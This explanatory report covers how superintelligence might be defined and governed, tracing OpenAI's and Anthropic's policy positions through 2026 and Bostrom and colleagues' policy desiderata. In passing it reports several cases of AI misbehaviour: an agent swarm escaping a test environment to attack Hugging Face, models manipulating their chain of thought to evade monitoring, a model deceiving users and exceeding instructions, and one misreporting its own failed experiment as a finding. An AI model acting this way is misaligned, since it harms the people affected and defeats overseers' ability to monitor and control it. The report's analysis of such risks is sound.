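# The governance of superintelligence, and the case for and against planning it early

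## What do AGI and superintelligence mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work about as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans, or than whole human organisations, in nearly every field. The governance of superintelligence covers the laws, agreements, institutions and company commitments that would determine who may build and use such systems, and how. As of December 2026, no publicly known system is superintelligent. Well-informed people disagree about whether the best current models count as AGI, partly because they judge the models' abilities differently and partly because they define AGI differently.

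"AGI" has never had one meaning. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article on military technology to describe systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Computer scientists later used it more loosely, for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine prominent definitions in a Google DeepMind paper, *Position: Levels of AGI*, and noted that this looser one doesn't specify which tasks or which people. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion, according to Aguirre (2025) in *Keep the Future Human*, a book-length essay by a physicist who wants governments to prevent both AGI and superintelligence.

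Aguirre also doubts that "human-level" AI is a coherent idea. People differ so much at any given kind of mental work that there is no single human level to reach. Intelligence also has many dimensions, which tend to rise together in people but need not in a machine, so an AI that matched people on average would be far better than them at some things and much worse at others.

### Four definitions of superintelligence

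Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, define superintelligence as a general AI "greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans" and capable of revolutionary technological and economic advances on timescales much shorter than those of present-day civilisation. The definition requires both, so a machine that was cleverer than everyone but could change little would not meet it. Bostrom and colleagues assumed, without arguing for it, that such a machine would arrive this century, and worked out what good policy would then require.

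In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever describe superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". This description is of little use on its own because the meaning of AGI is itself uncertain. They give a better sense of scale when they call it conceivable that, within ten years, AI systems will exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

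Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a scale. They rank a system by comparing it with adults who have the relevant skill, so that an AI's written English competes only with that of fluent writers:

- Level 1, "Emerging": equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
- Level 2, "Competent": at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, "Expert": at least the 90th percentile.
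- Level 4, "Exceptional" (formerly "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, "Superhuman": better than all humans.

Morris and colleagues rate narrow and general systems separately. They rate AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Level 5 narrow AI because it does that one task better than the world's top scientists. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT as Level 1 general AI, but that rating does not cover the models of 2026. They think Level 2 general AI best matches most older definitions of AGI, and they call Level 5 general AI artificial superintelligence.

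Aguirre suggests that the letters A-G-I can stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that "full" AGI combines all three. Such a system can do essentially every human cognitive task at or above the level of top experts, without help or oversight. No single person can do all of this, and Aguirre compares its ability to that of a large group of top experts combined. Superintelligence goes further, outperforming collective human expertise across all domains.

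| Definition | Compared with | Breadth | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and colleagues | Human cognitive capacities, and the pace of present-day civilisation | General, with effects in a very wide range of sectors | Not a stated condition |
| OpenAI | Experts for skill, a very large corporation for output | Most domains | Not mentioned in the post; OpenAI's charter makes it part of AGI |
| Morris and colleagues | Every individual human | Most cognitive tasks | Graded on a separate scale |
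| Aguirre | Collective human expertise | All domains | Required, as part of full AGI |

Whether AI is compared with individuals or organisations probably matters most. A system might beat every individual specialist in nearly every subject but be unable to match the output of a national laboratory with thousands of staff. It would be superintelligent on the DeepMind scale but only AGI on Aguirre's definition, so two people could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether superintelligence had arrived. Comparing AI with organisations also makes quantity matter, because a large company gets much of its output from the number of people working at once, and many copies of one model could also work at once. At minimum, Aguirre pictures superintelligence as a great many AGIs, each better than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating well.

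If superintelligence must cover "all" domains, a system with one lasting gap never qualifies. Requiring only "most" domains avoids this, but someone then has to choose the list of tasks. Morris and colleagues leave the list open and do not specify what share of the tasks a system must master, saying only that it should be very high and probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that the DeepMind scale sorts systems into just "narrow" and "general". They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that certification, the choice of benchmarks and any later revision remain tied to the laboratory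 that wrote the scale. That would be awkward if a legal duty ever depended on a system's level.

The definitions differ more sharply on autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without human direction. Morris and colleagues treat it as a design choice. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but a developer could build a Level 5 system and let it work only as a consultant that answers when asked. Aguirre would not call a system AGI unless it had high autonomy, however capable it was, and Aguirre's policy proposals depend on being able to build very capable tools without high autonomy.

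Companies also use "superintelligence" for their own products and aims. Meta uses "personal superintelligence" for AI that helps each user pursue their own goals, and Microsoft uses "humanist superintelligence" for advanced AI meant to stay under human control. Both phrases describe what the AI is for without setting a level of ability that an outsider could test.

### Alignment, self-improvement and governance

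Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The first difficulty is deciding whose intentions count. If a user asks for help with a crime, an AI loyal to that user will behave differently from one that serves society at large. The next is getting the system to act on those intentions reliably. Aguirre thinks the deepest problem is getting a system to hold the intended aims and not merely act as if it did. Training works on behaviour, and a system can behave well whether or not it holds those aims.

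Recursive self-improvement means AI systems driving the development of their own more capable successors. Aguirre describes it as the extreme form of a feedback loop that is already running. In this loop, commercial success pays for better hardware over years, AI assists human researchers on new models over one or two years, and AI systems generate training data over months and write their own software tools in days or weeks. In March 2025, Aguirre listed the final stage, in which AI systems improve themselves autonomously, as not yet possible. The loop has tightened since. The newsletter Latent Space reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated AI research intern he had wanted.

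An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. The idea goes back to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. If AI systems do AI research, and each generation does it better than the last, then each new generation may arrive sooner. Bostrom and colleagues call this outcome plausible. It is not guaranteed, because research may get harder as it advances, and because building chips and running large training jobs take time that greater intelligence alone may not eliminate. Superintelligence does not require an intelligence explosion, since AI could also become superintelligent gradually, over decades of ordinary research.

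In this report, as in the work of Bostrom and colleagues, governance includes norms and arrangements that come from AI companies, investors and non-governmental organisations as well as from governments. Definitions matter to all of these, but most of all to law, because the terms in a statute determine what it covers. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, gives an example of how a term can fail. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. As chips got faster, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls did less and less to keep computing power from American adversaries. The review also warns that courts in many countries read legal terms in their ordinary meaning, which may differ from the one experts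 have in mind. A law that used the word "superintelligence" without defining it would have this problem.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. An OpenAI system, for example, produced a 1,147-page written proof about Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind the physics of elementary particles and the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Test scores have also risen quickly. In March 2025, Aguirre cited a score of 25% on FrontierMath, a set of problems designed to challenge elite mathematicians, as a sign of rapid progress. OpenAI's announcement of its newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4,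 the test's hardest problems.

Ordinary office work has turned out to be harder. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The October 2026 round tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and the two leaders averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. They also caution that the models may have earned the easier marks, so a score of 65% need not mean they are 65% of the way to automating the work. Epoch ran the test on newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How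 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

This is a small test from one employer, and it leaves out work the models have already taken over. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task, for example, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The failures are still informative. GPT-6 Astra, which scored almost perfectly in mathematics, ran a pilot experiment in which it allowed the models under study so little text that 22% of the runs could return no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on work that called for judgement. Ability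 varies even among well-defined fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 at programming.

An AI can surpass every human in one field before it qualifies as AGI. AlphaFold, a specialised system, did so years ago, and general models now show something similar in mathematics. AGI therefore need not arrive on a single date, and judgements about whether it had arrived differed in the autumn of 2026. Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 post, said at the September launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI was here. In November, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, on a definition limited to intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, was impressed by a business plan the model produced but doubted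 that it could yet run the business consistently on its own.

Superintelligence could also arrive one field at a time, with people arguing throughout about whether AI had surpassed humans in enough fields to qualify. The order in which AI gained abilities would matter. Morris and colleagues give the example of an AI that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, which could make it dangerous well before it reached any general threshold.

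The case for governing superintelligence in particular rests on two claims, and OpenAI's 2023 post makes both. The first is that superintelligence needs governance beyond the rules that suit human-level AI, and the second is that work on this governance should start before such systems exist. A person can accept either claim without the other. For example, someone might agree that superintelligence would require new institutions but think nobody yet knows enough to design them. Another person might want existing regulators to start preparing now without seeing any need for separate institutions.

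## What have AI companies said about governing superintelligence?

In May 2023, six months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI argued briefly that society couldn't afford to wait for a superintelligence disaster and then react. Superintelligence, it said, would be more powerful than any technology people had dealt with before and might threaten human survival. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever compared it with nuclear energy and synthetic biology, and offered three proposals as a starting point.

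### OpenAI's proposals of May 2023

OpenAI wanted the leading developers to coordinate, so that safety work and society's adjustment could keep pace with the technology. It suggested that governments could set up a joint project that included existing efforts. Alternatively, developers could agree to limit how much the most capable AI improved each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. OpenAI did not give a figure for this limit or say how to measure improvement.

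OpenAI also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could voluntarily adopt parts of this regime first, and individual countries could follow. OpenAI wanted the authority to focus on existential risk and leave matters such as what an AI may say to national governments.

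The remaining proposal was technical research on how to make a superintelligence safe, which OpenAI described as an open question.

OpenAI intended these proposals only for systems above "a significant capability threshold", and wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build weaker models without licences or audits. It thought the models of 2023 posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and worried that applying the proposals to them would distract from superintelligence. It wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, with people around the world democratically deciding their limits, but said it didn't know how to design such a process.

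OpenAI gave two reasons for building superintelligence despite the danger. It expected enormous benefits, and it thought that preventing superintelligence would be risky and difficult. It argued that the rewards are great, the cost of building it falls every year, and more groups are trying, so stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

This argument is in tension with the proposed inspection agency, which would also have to track computing power around the world. Falling costs would weaken the agency too, because a dangerous project would need less and less of the computing power it tracks. The agency and a permanent ban probably differ in degree. Inspectors would watch a small number of very large projects, most of which would want to operate legally, while a permanent ban would have to catch everyone indefinitely, including people with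 every reason to hide. The surveillance argument therefore counts much more against a permanent ban than against a temporary slowdown, such as OpenAI's own proposed yearly cap.

### OpenAI's position from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) contrasted two views of the future. On one view, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet. Society has time to adapt, and conventional policy should work. OpenAI put the models of November 2025 in this category and wanted minimal new regulation for almost all uses of them, and certainly not different rules in each of the fifty American states. On the other view, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen. OpenAI reasoned that if society can't adapt to this in the normal way, "typical regulation" can't be expected to do much either. It thought developers would probably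 have to work closely with the executive branches and safety institutes of several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

Rapid change justifies doubts about slow legislation, but not much doubt about inspections and audits, which OpenAI itself had proposed for superintelligence in 2023. OpenAI left the international inspectorate out of its 2025 post, but raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. It also said that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it.

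OpenAI's next contribution, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), was first released in April and was mostly about the economy. It argued that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" on the way to superintelligence. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that the paper's ideas ranged from public wealth funds to shorter working weeks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Goldman that the paper improved on vaguer predecessors, and he praised its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. Soribel Feliz, a former adviser to the US Senate, had heard all of the ideas in Senate forums in 2023 and 2024. She thought they were sound but that OpenAI had named solutions without building mechanisms to achieve them.

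OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) is a blueprint for a US federal law covering frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Large developers would have to assess severe risks, publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. Once it had enough staff and expertise, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, would test the most capable ones before release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. In exchange, Congress would override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI said recursive self-improvement could be "the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade" and wanted CAISI to find ways to measure it, because policymakers had no reliable ones.

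People who worry about AI risk responded fairly well to the blueprint. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called it a serious starting point. But in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he feared that the penalties would be too small to force compliance, that the federal government might not enforce the law, and that states would lose the power to act and Congress would never return to the subject.

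Six days after the blueprint, Altman and Pachocki (2026) revived the proposal for an international organisation in *Built for broad benefit*. They wrote that one of its goals should be to let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". In the same post, they listed an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals and thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

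OpenAI's tone became much more urgent in September. That summer, a swarm of its AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face without any human telling them to. OpenAI paused some training in response, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) then warned that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and said he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences.

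Much of Pachocki's concern is about monitoring. OpenAI's main way of checking for hidden misbehaviour has been reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This is becoming less reliable because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out. Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. He also wanted the companies' own safety policies to become mandatory conditions for continued development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Kahn names three such policies, all voluntary: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

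Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend them against other AI. Kahn calls this circular, because the proposed defense against powerful AI is more powerful AI. That seems slightly unfair, since a defender's system could be trustworthy even if an attacker's was not. But developers would have to know which of their systems they could trust, and Pachocki says in his account of monitoring that they are getting worse at judging this.

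Three days later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer turned the essay's ideas into requests to governments. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned. He also called for compatible international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop". He wrote that safety should come first if developers couldn't meet a safety standard without slowing the growth of capabilities. He endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, and Lehane said the recent jump in capabilities had changed its view.

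### What changed and what did not

OpenAI's position has changed most on the models already in use. In 2023 it opposed licences and audits for anything well below superintelligence. By June 2026 it wanted compulsory evaluations and annual audits for the best models on the market. The two positions may be consistent, because the models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023. But in November 2025 OpenAI was still asking for minimal new burdens on almost all uses of AI, so most of the shift took place in about seven months.

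OpenAI also changed its mind about what should trigger special rules. In 2023 the trigger was a certain level of ability, but in 2026 the company was more concerned with AI improving AI. This can begin while systems still have obvious weaknesses, so the rules might be needed well before anyone agreed that superintelligence had arrived.

Slowing down became a more prominent part of OpenAI's plan. In 2023, a yearly cap on growth in AI capability was one of several ways it suggested to coordinate development. By September 2026, its chief scientist hoped for voluntary slowdowns, and the company wanted governments to agree on when development should stop. It still had not proposed a specific level of risk or capability for stopping.

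OpenAI's proposals for enforcement became more modest. The international authority it proposed in 2023 could have restricted deployment, while under the June blueprint CAISI could only make recommendations. Pachocki's mandatory conditions are closer to the 2023 proposal, but Lehane, writing after Pachocki, still presented the blueprint as the path to a federal law.

OpenAI continued to favour lighter rules for developers far from the frontier and an international organisation in the long run. It also kept building systems that it considered potentially catastrophic. In 2023 it justified this partly by saying that superintelligence would be very hard to stop. Pachocki's justification is that research towards recursive self-improvement is the only way for OpenAI to stay at the frontier, although he added that speeding up may not be the right choice for researchers collectively.

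### Anthropic's position

Anthropic first supported rules for existing AI, then moved towards rules for much stronger systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. In 2023 and 2024, the company could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might itself escape human control, but it didn't know what form these risks would take or how to test for them. Amodei argues that a law written then could easily have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in 2026, SB 315 in Illinois.

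By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, especially in the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. He wanted the United States to regulate frontier AI roughly as it regulates aircraft, with mandatory independent testing and government power to block unsafe models. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He thought AI might later resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and require harsher measures, but he didn't want to "get ahead of ourselves" by designing them now. He preferred to write rules for the dangers already emerging and lay foundations for tightening those rules quickly.

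In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They expected Anthropic to take part if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and someone would have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification would be harder than it was for missiles, because developers can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo and whoever cheats might take the lead. Favaro and Clark thought a pause by one company would achieve much less and would mainly change who was in front.

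Anthropic had promised to pause on its own under some conditions, but it dropped its unilateral commitments in February 2026, as The Next Web (2026) noted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The case for dropping them is reasonable if the companies that would take the lead are much less careful. That case got weaker when OpenAI also began to call for slowdowns, though OpenAI's calls don't restrain less cautious developers elsewhere. A promise to pause only if everyone else does is also easy to make, because the condition may never be met.

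In September, Amodei went further. He now thought that AI companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models, because AI-assisted research had sped up sharply since the summer and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

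- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

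Amodei distinguished this "pacing" from a halt, since training would continue. He still thought the pause some people proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. But he believed an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk. In November, he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

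### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft of a federal safety bill in Congress when Politico published it on October 16. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

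The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had told Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law (American Bazaar, 2026). The table compares the draft with what the two companies had asked for that month.

| | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Anthropic's public position, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 |
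|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | CAISI, plus private assessors that it certifies | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and can certify themselves |
| Who can block a release | Not CAISI; the developer decides | The government, on four kinds of risk | A federal court, on three kinds of risk |
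| State laws | Override those on the same frontier risks | Keep them unless Congress passes a rigorous law | Override those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

The draft gives the government a formal way to stop a model, which OpenAI's blueprint doesn't. But it is weaker than Amodei's own essay on who may evaluate models, and it drops automated AI research from the grounds for blocking one. For superintelligence, this may be the most important omission. A model whose main danger is that it could build a more powerful successor might not pose an imminent risk of any listed harm until it was too late to prevent that harm.

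Most critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft much weaker and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

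Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company's draft bill didn't contain everything it wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said the damage thresholds came from California law and promised to rewrite the section on state laws. He defended the role of the courts as a guard against abuse of a substantial power, and compared the procedure to the way courts handle urgent workplace hazards and chemical risks. Mowshowitz objected that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He added that even in workplace safety cases, an official can get a temporary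 court order without giving notice.

Cimino has a point about abuse, since a government that could halt any model at will could also use the threat to punish a company it disliked. That risk justifies prompt court review, but it isn't a reason to let evaluators work without a licence when they might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

### Are the companies acting in their own interest?

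Some critics think that AI companies talk about future systems to avoid rules on present ones. OpenAI's record up to early 2026 gives them plenty of evidence, because the company proposed an international authority for superintelligence while opposing audits for the products it was selling. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the April 2026 paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". According to Goldman, he complained that such large social changes would need serious political effort, and he wanted the industry to put its money and lobbying skill behind them.

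Political money linked to OpenAI's leaders was backing lighter AI regulation. The fund Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on getting supporters of that approach into Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Goldman identifies Brockman as the fund's biggest donor and reports that people consider Lehane a force behind it. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Calvin has also accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine California's SB 53 while it was being debated. In September 2026, Lehane listed both laws among those OpenAI had supported.

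The charge fits OpenAI less well than it did, because the federal rules it now wants would apply to its current models, and Lehane endorsed the four California bills while they were still awaiting the governor's signature, when support could make a difference. A narrower version of the charge still holds, because OpenAI wants Congress to remove the states' power to regulate frontier risks in return for an evaluator that can't block anything.

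The other common criticism, aimed mostly at Anthropic, is that companies ask for restraint while racing ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was talking about an industry-wide pause just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Scientific American noted that such warnings can look like a business strategy to sceptics. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company that is winning. A coordinated slowdown would tend to preserve the competitors' current ranking. Amodei himself says one merit of pacing is that developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

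On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers cited the abandoned pause commitments. The Next Web reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl. This range shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, though the signatories probably wouldn't agree on what the company should do instead.

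The sacrifices AI companies have made are better evidence than what they have written. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour AI safety rules, and it committed to admitting outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. Despite being in a close race, it also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

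The delay was also limited. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions, as this one reportedly did more often, is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI applied its own standards, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode is evidence that the company will delay a product for safety reasons. Slowing development overall would be a much larger concession, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet shown that it would do so while its rivals continued.

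The companies' self-interest is a good reason to read their legal drafts more closely than their essays, but not to dismiss the underlying claims. Lucia Velasco, an economist and former head of AI policy at a United Nations office, told Goldman that OpenAI was the most interested party in the debate it was trying to start. She thought the company shouldn't also be the one to finish it, but that its ideas deserved to be taken seriously. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn were also working out policy for superintelligence in 2016, years before either company sold a chatbot.

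## What would make superintelligence harder to govern than human-level AI?

People who disagree about politics will also disagree about how to govern superintelligence, so a list of recommended policies may persuade only readers who share the values behind it. Bostrom and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking in which direction superintelligence should shift people's priorities, whatever their starting point. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point, like a wind map.

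### The vector field method

Bostrom and colleagues look for claims about how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change the weight someone gives to a policy goal, such as economic equality, whatever that weight is today. In the simplest case, everyone should add the same amount to their current weight. A socialist and a libertarian would still give equality different weights, but both would have moved the same way. The new circumstances can also change what a goal means. For example, some kinds of inequality might stop mattering while others came to matter more.

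The method is useful only if f follows a pattern. If superintelligence affected each ideology in its own way, f would be a lookup table with one entry per ideology, and nobody could learn anything general from it. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude changes that nobody would want everyone to make. If Y gave two countries more reason to attack each other, both would move in the same direction, but neither would endorse "attack each other more" as a general policy.

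What remains is a list of "desiderata", or qualities that a good policy would have, in four groups: efficiency, allocation, population and process.

### What the circumstances call for

Efficiency means making the total available as large as possible and not wasting it. Superintelligence could greatly speed up research, so people should care more about reaching its benefits, and doing so while those now alive can enjoy them. Bostrom and colleagues think these benefits might include an end to biological ageing, so anyone who wants their family to live a very long time would have a strong reason to want quick progress. But the chance that AI destroys humanity might not be very small, so people should also care more about safety research and caution.

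Failures to cooperate could also be catastrophic. Developers racing each other might skip safety work, or a superintelligence might help someone invent a weapon that is cheap, easy to build and able to kill everyone. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want "conditional stabilization", the ability to take drastic measures in time, such as intensive global surveillance, if nothing else could prevent a catastrophe. They also worry about turbulence, because international norms and institutions usually take years or decades to build, and rapid change could break existing agreements or lead to hasty laws. A good path would keep political systems stable while they adapt.

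Allocation concerns who gets the wealth and power. Superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had no say in it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Because she would share the risk, fairness requires that she also get some of the benefits. Superintelligence could also concentrate wealth and power or shift them to different people. If machines replace workers, more income goes to the owners of capital, and capital income is less evenly spread than wages. The first developer might gain a decisive advantage. Automated security forces could let a regime survive without public support. People who dislike such upheavals, or expect to lose from them, should give more weight to continuity. Since nobody yet knows who the winners will be, most people have reason to agree early to share the gains, as a form of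 insurance.

The remaining circumstance under allocation is extreme abundance, and Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone in the world. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, that would cost about $304 trillion a year. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for differences in prices between countries, so the policy would have cost two to four times everything the world produced. For it to cost only 5% of output, the economy would have to be much larger:

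$304 trillion ÷ 0.05 ≈ $6,080 trillion

This is roughly 50 to 75 times the output of 2017, depending on the starting figure, or about six doublings (a factor of 64). Over the past century, output per person has doubled about every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that once software copies of human brains exist, the economy might double every year or even every month. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years.

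In 2017, 5% of world output would have given each person less than $1,000, so someone who cared only a little about strangers would have had good reason to oppose a global income. In the richer world, the same slight concern might be enough to support it. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people's average generosity would then matter less than whether those in power were generous at all, because even slight generosity would have a large effect. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity. The policy would be affordable, but whoever owned the machines would still have to agree to pay, or somebody would need enough power to make them.

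Population concerns the creation of new minds. Some AI systems might be able to suffer, perhaps well before they reached human-level intelligence, and people could easily overlook this because a program on a chip has no face or voice. Preventing their mistreatment becomes a policy goal. Digital minds would also be easy to copy. Many countries support children whose parents can't, but no country could do this if a parent could create a million children in an afternoon. If digital minds could vote, a society would similarly have to deny the vote to some persons, restrict the creation of new ones, or let power go to whoever paid for the most copies. Bostrom and colleagues want rules on these choices in place beforehand.

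Superintelligence would make the decision-making process harder because it would be new and raise deep philosophical as well as technical questions, so decision-makers would need more wisdom and technical understanding than usual. Events might move quickly, so governments would need to decide quickly or be able to slow development, as Amodei recommended in September 2026. Old principles might also stop working. For example, most societies let people make almost any deal they agree to, but agreement would prove very little if, as Bostrom and colleagues imagine, a "super-persuader" could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Political participation might also lose one of its justifications, because a superintelligence might already have all the information that millions of voters could provide, though people could still value taking part for its own sake. Governments would need to be able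 to revise such principles, so Bostrom and colleagues also call for adaptability.

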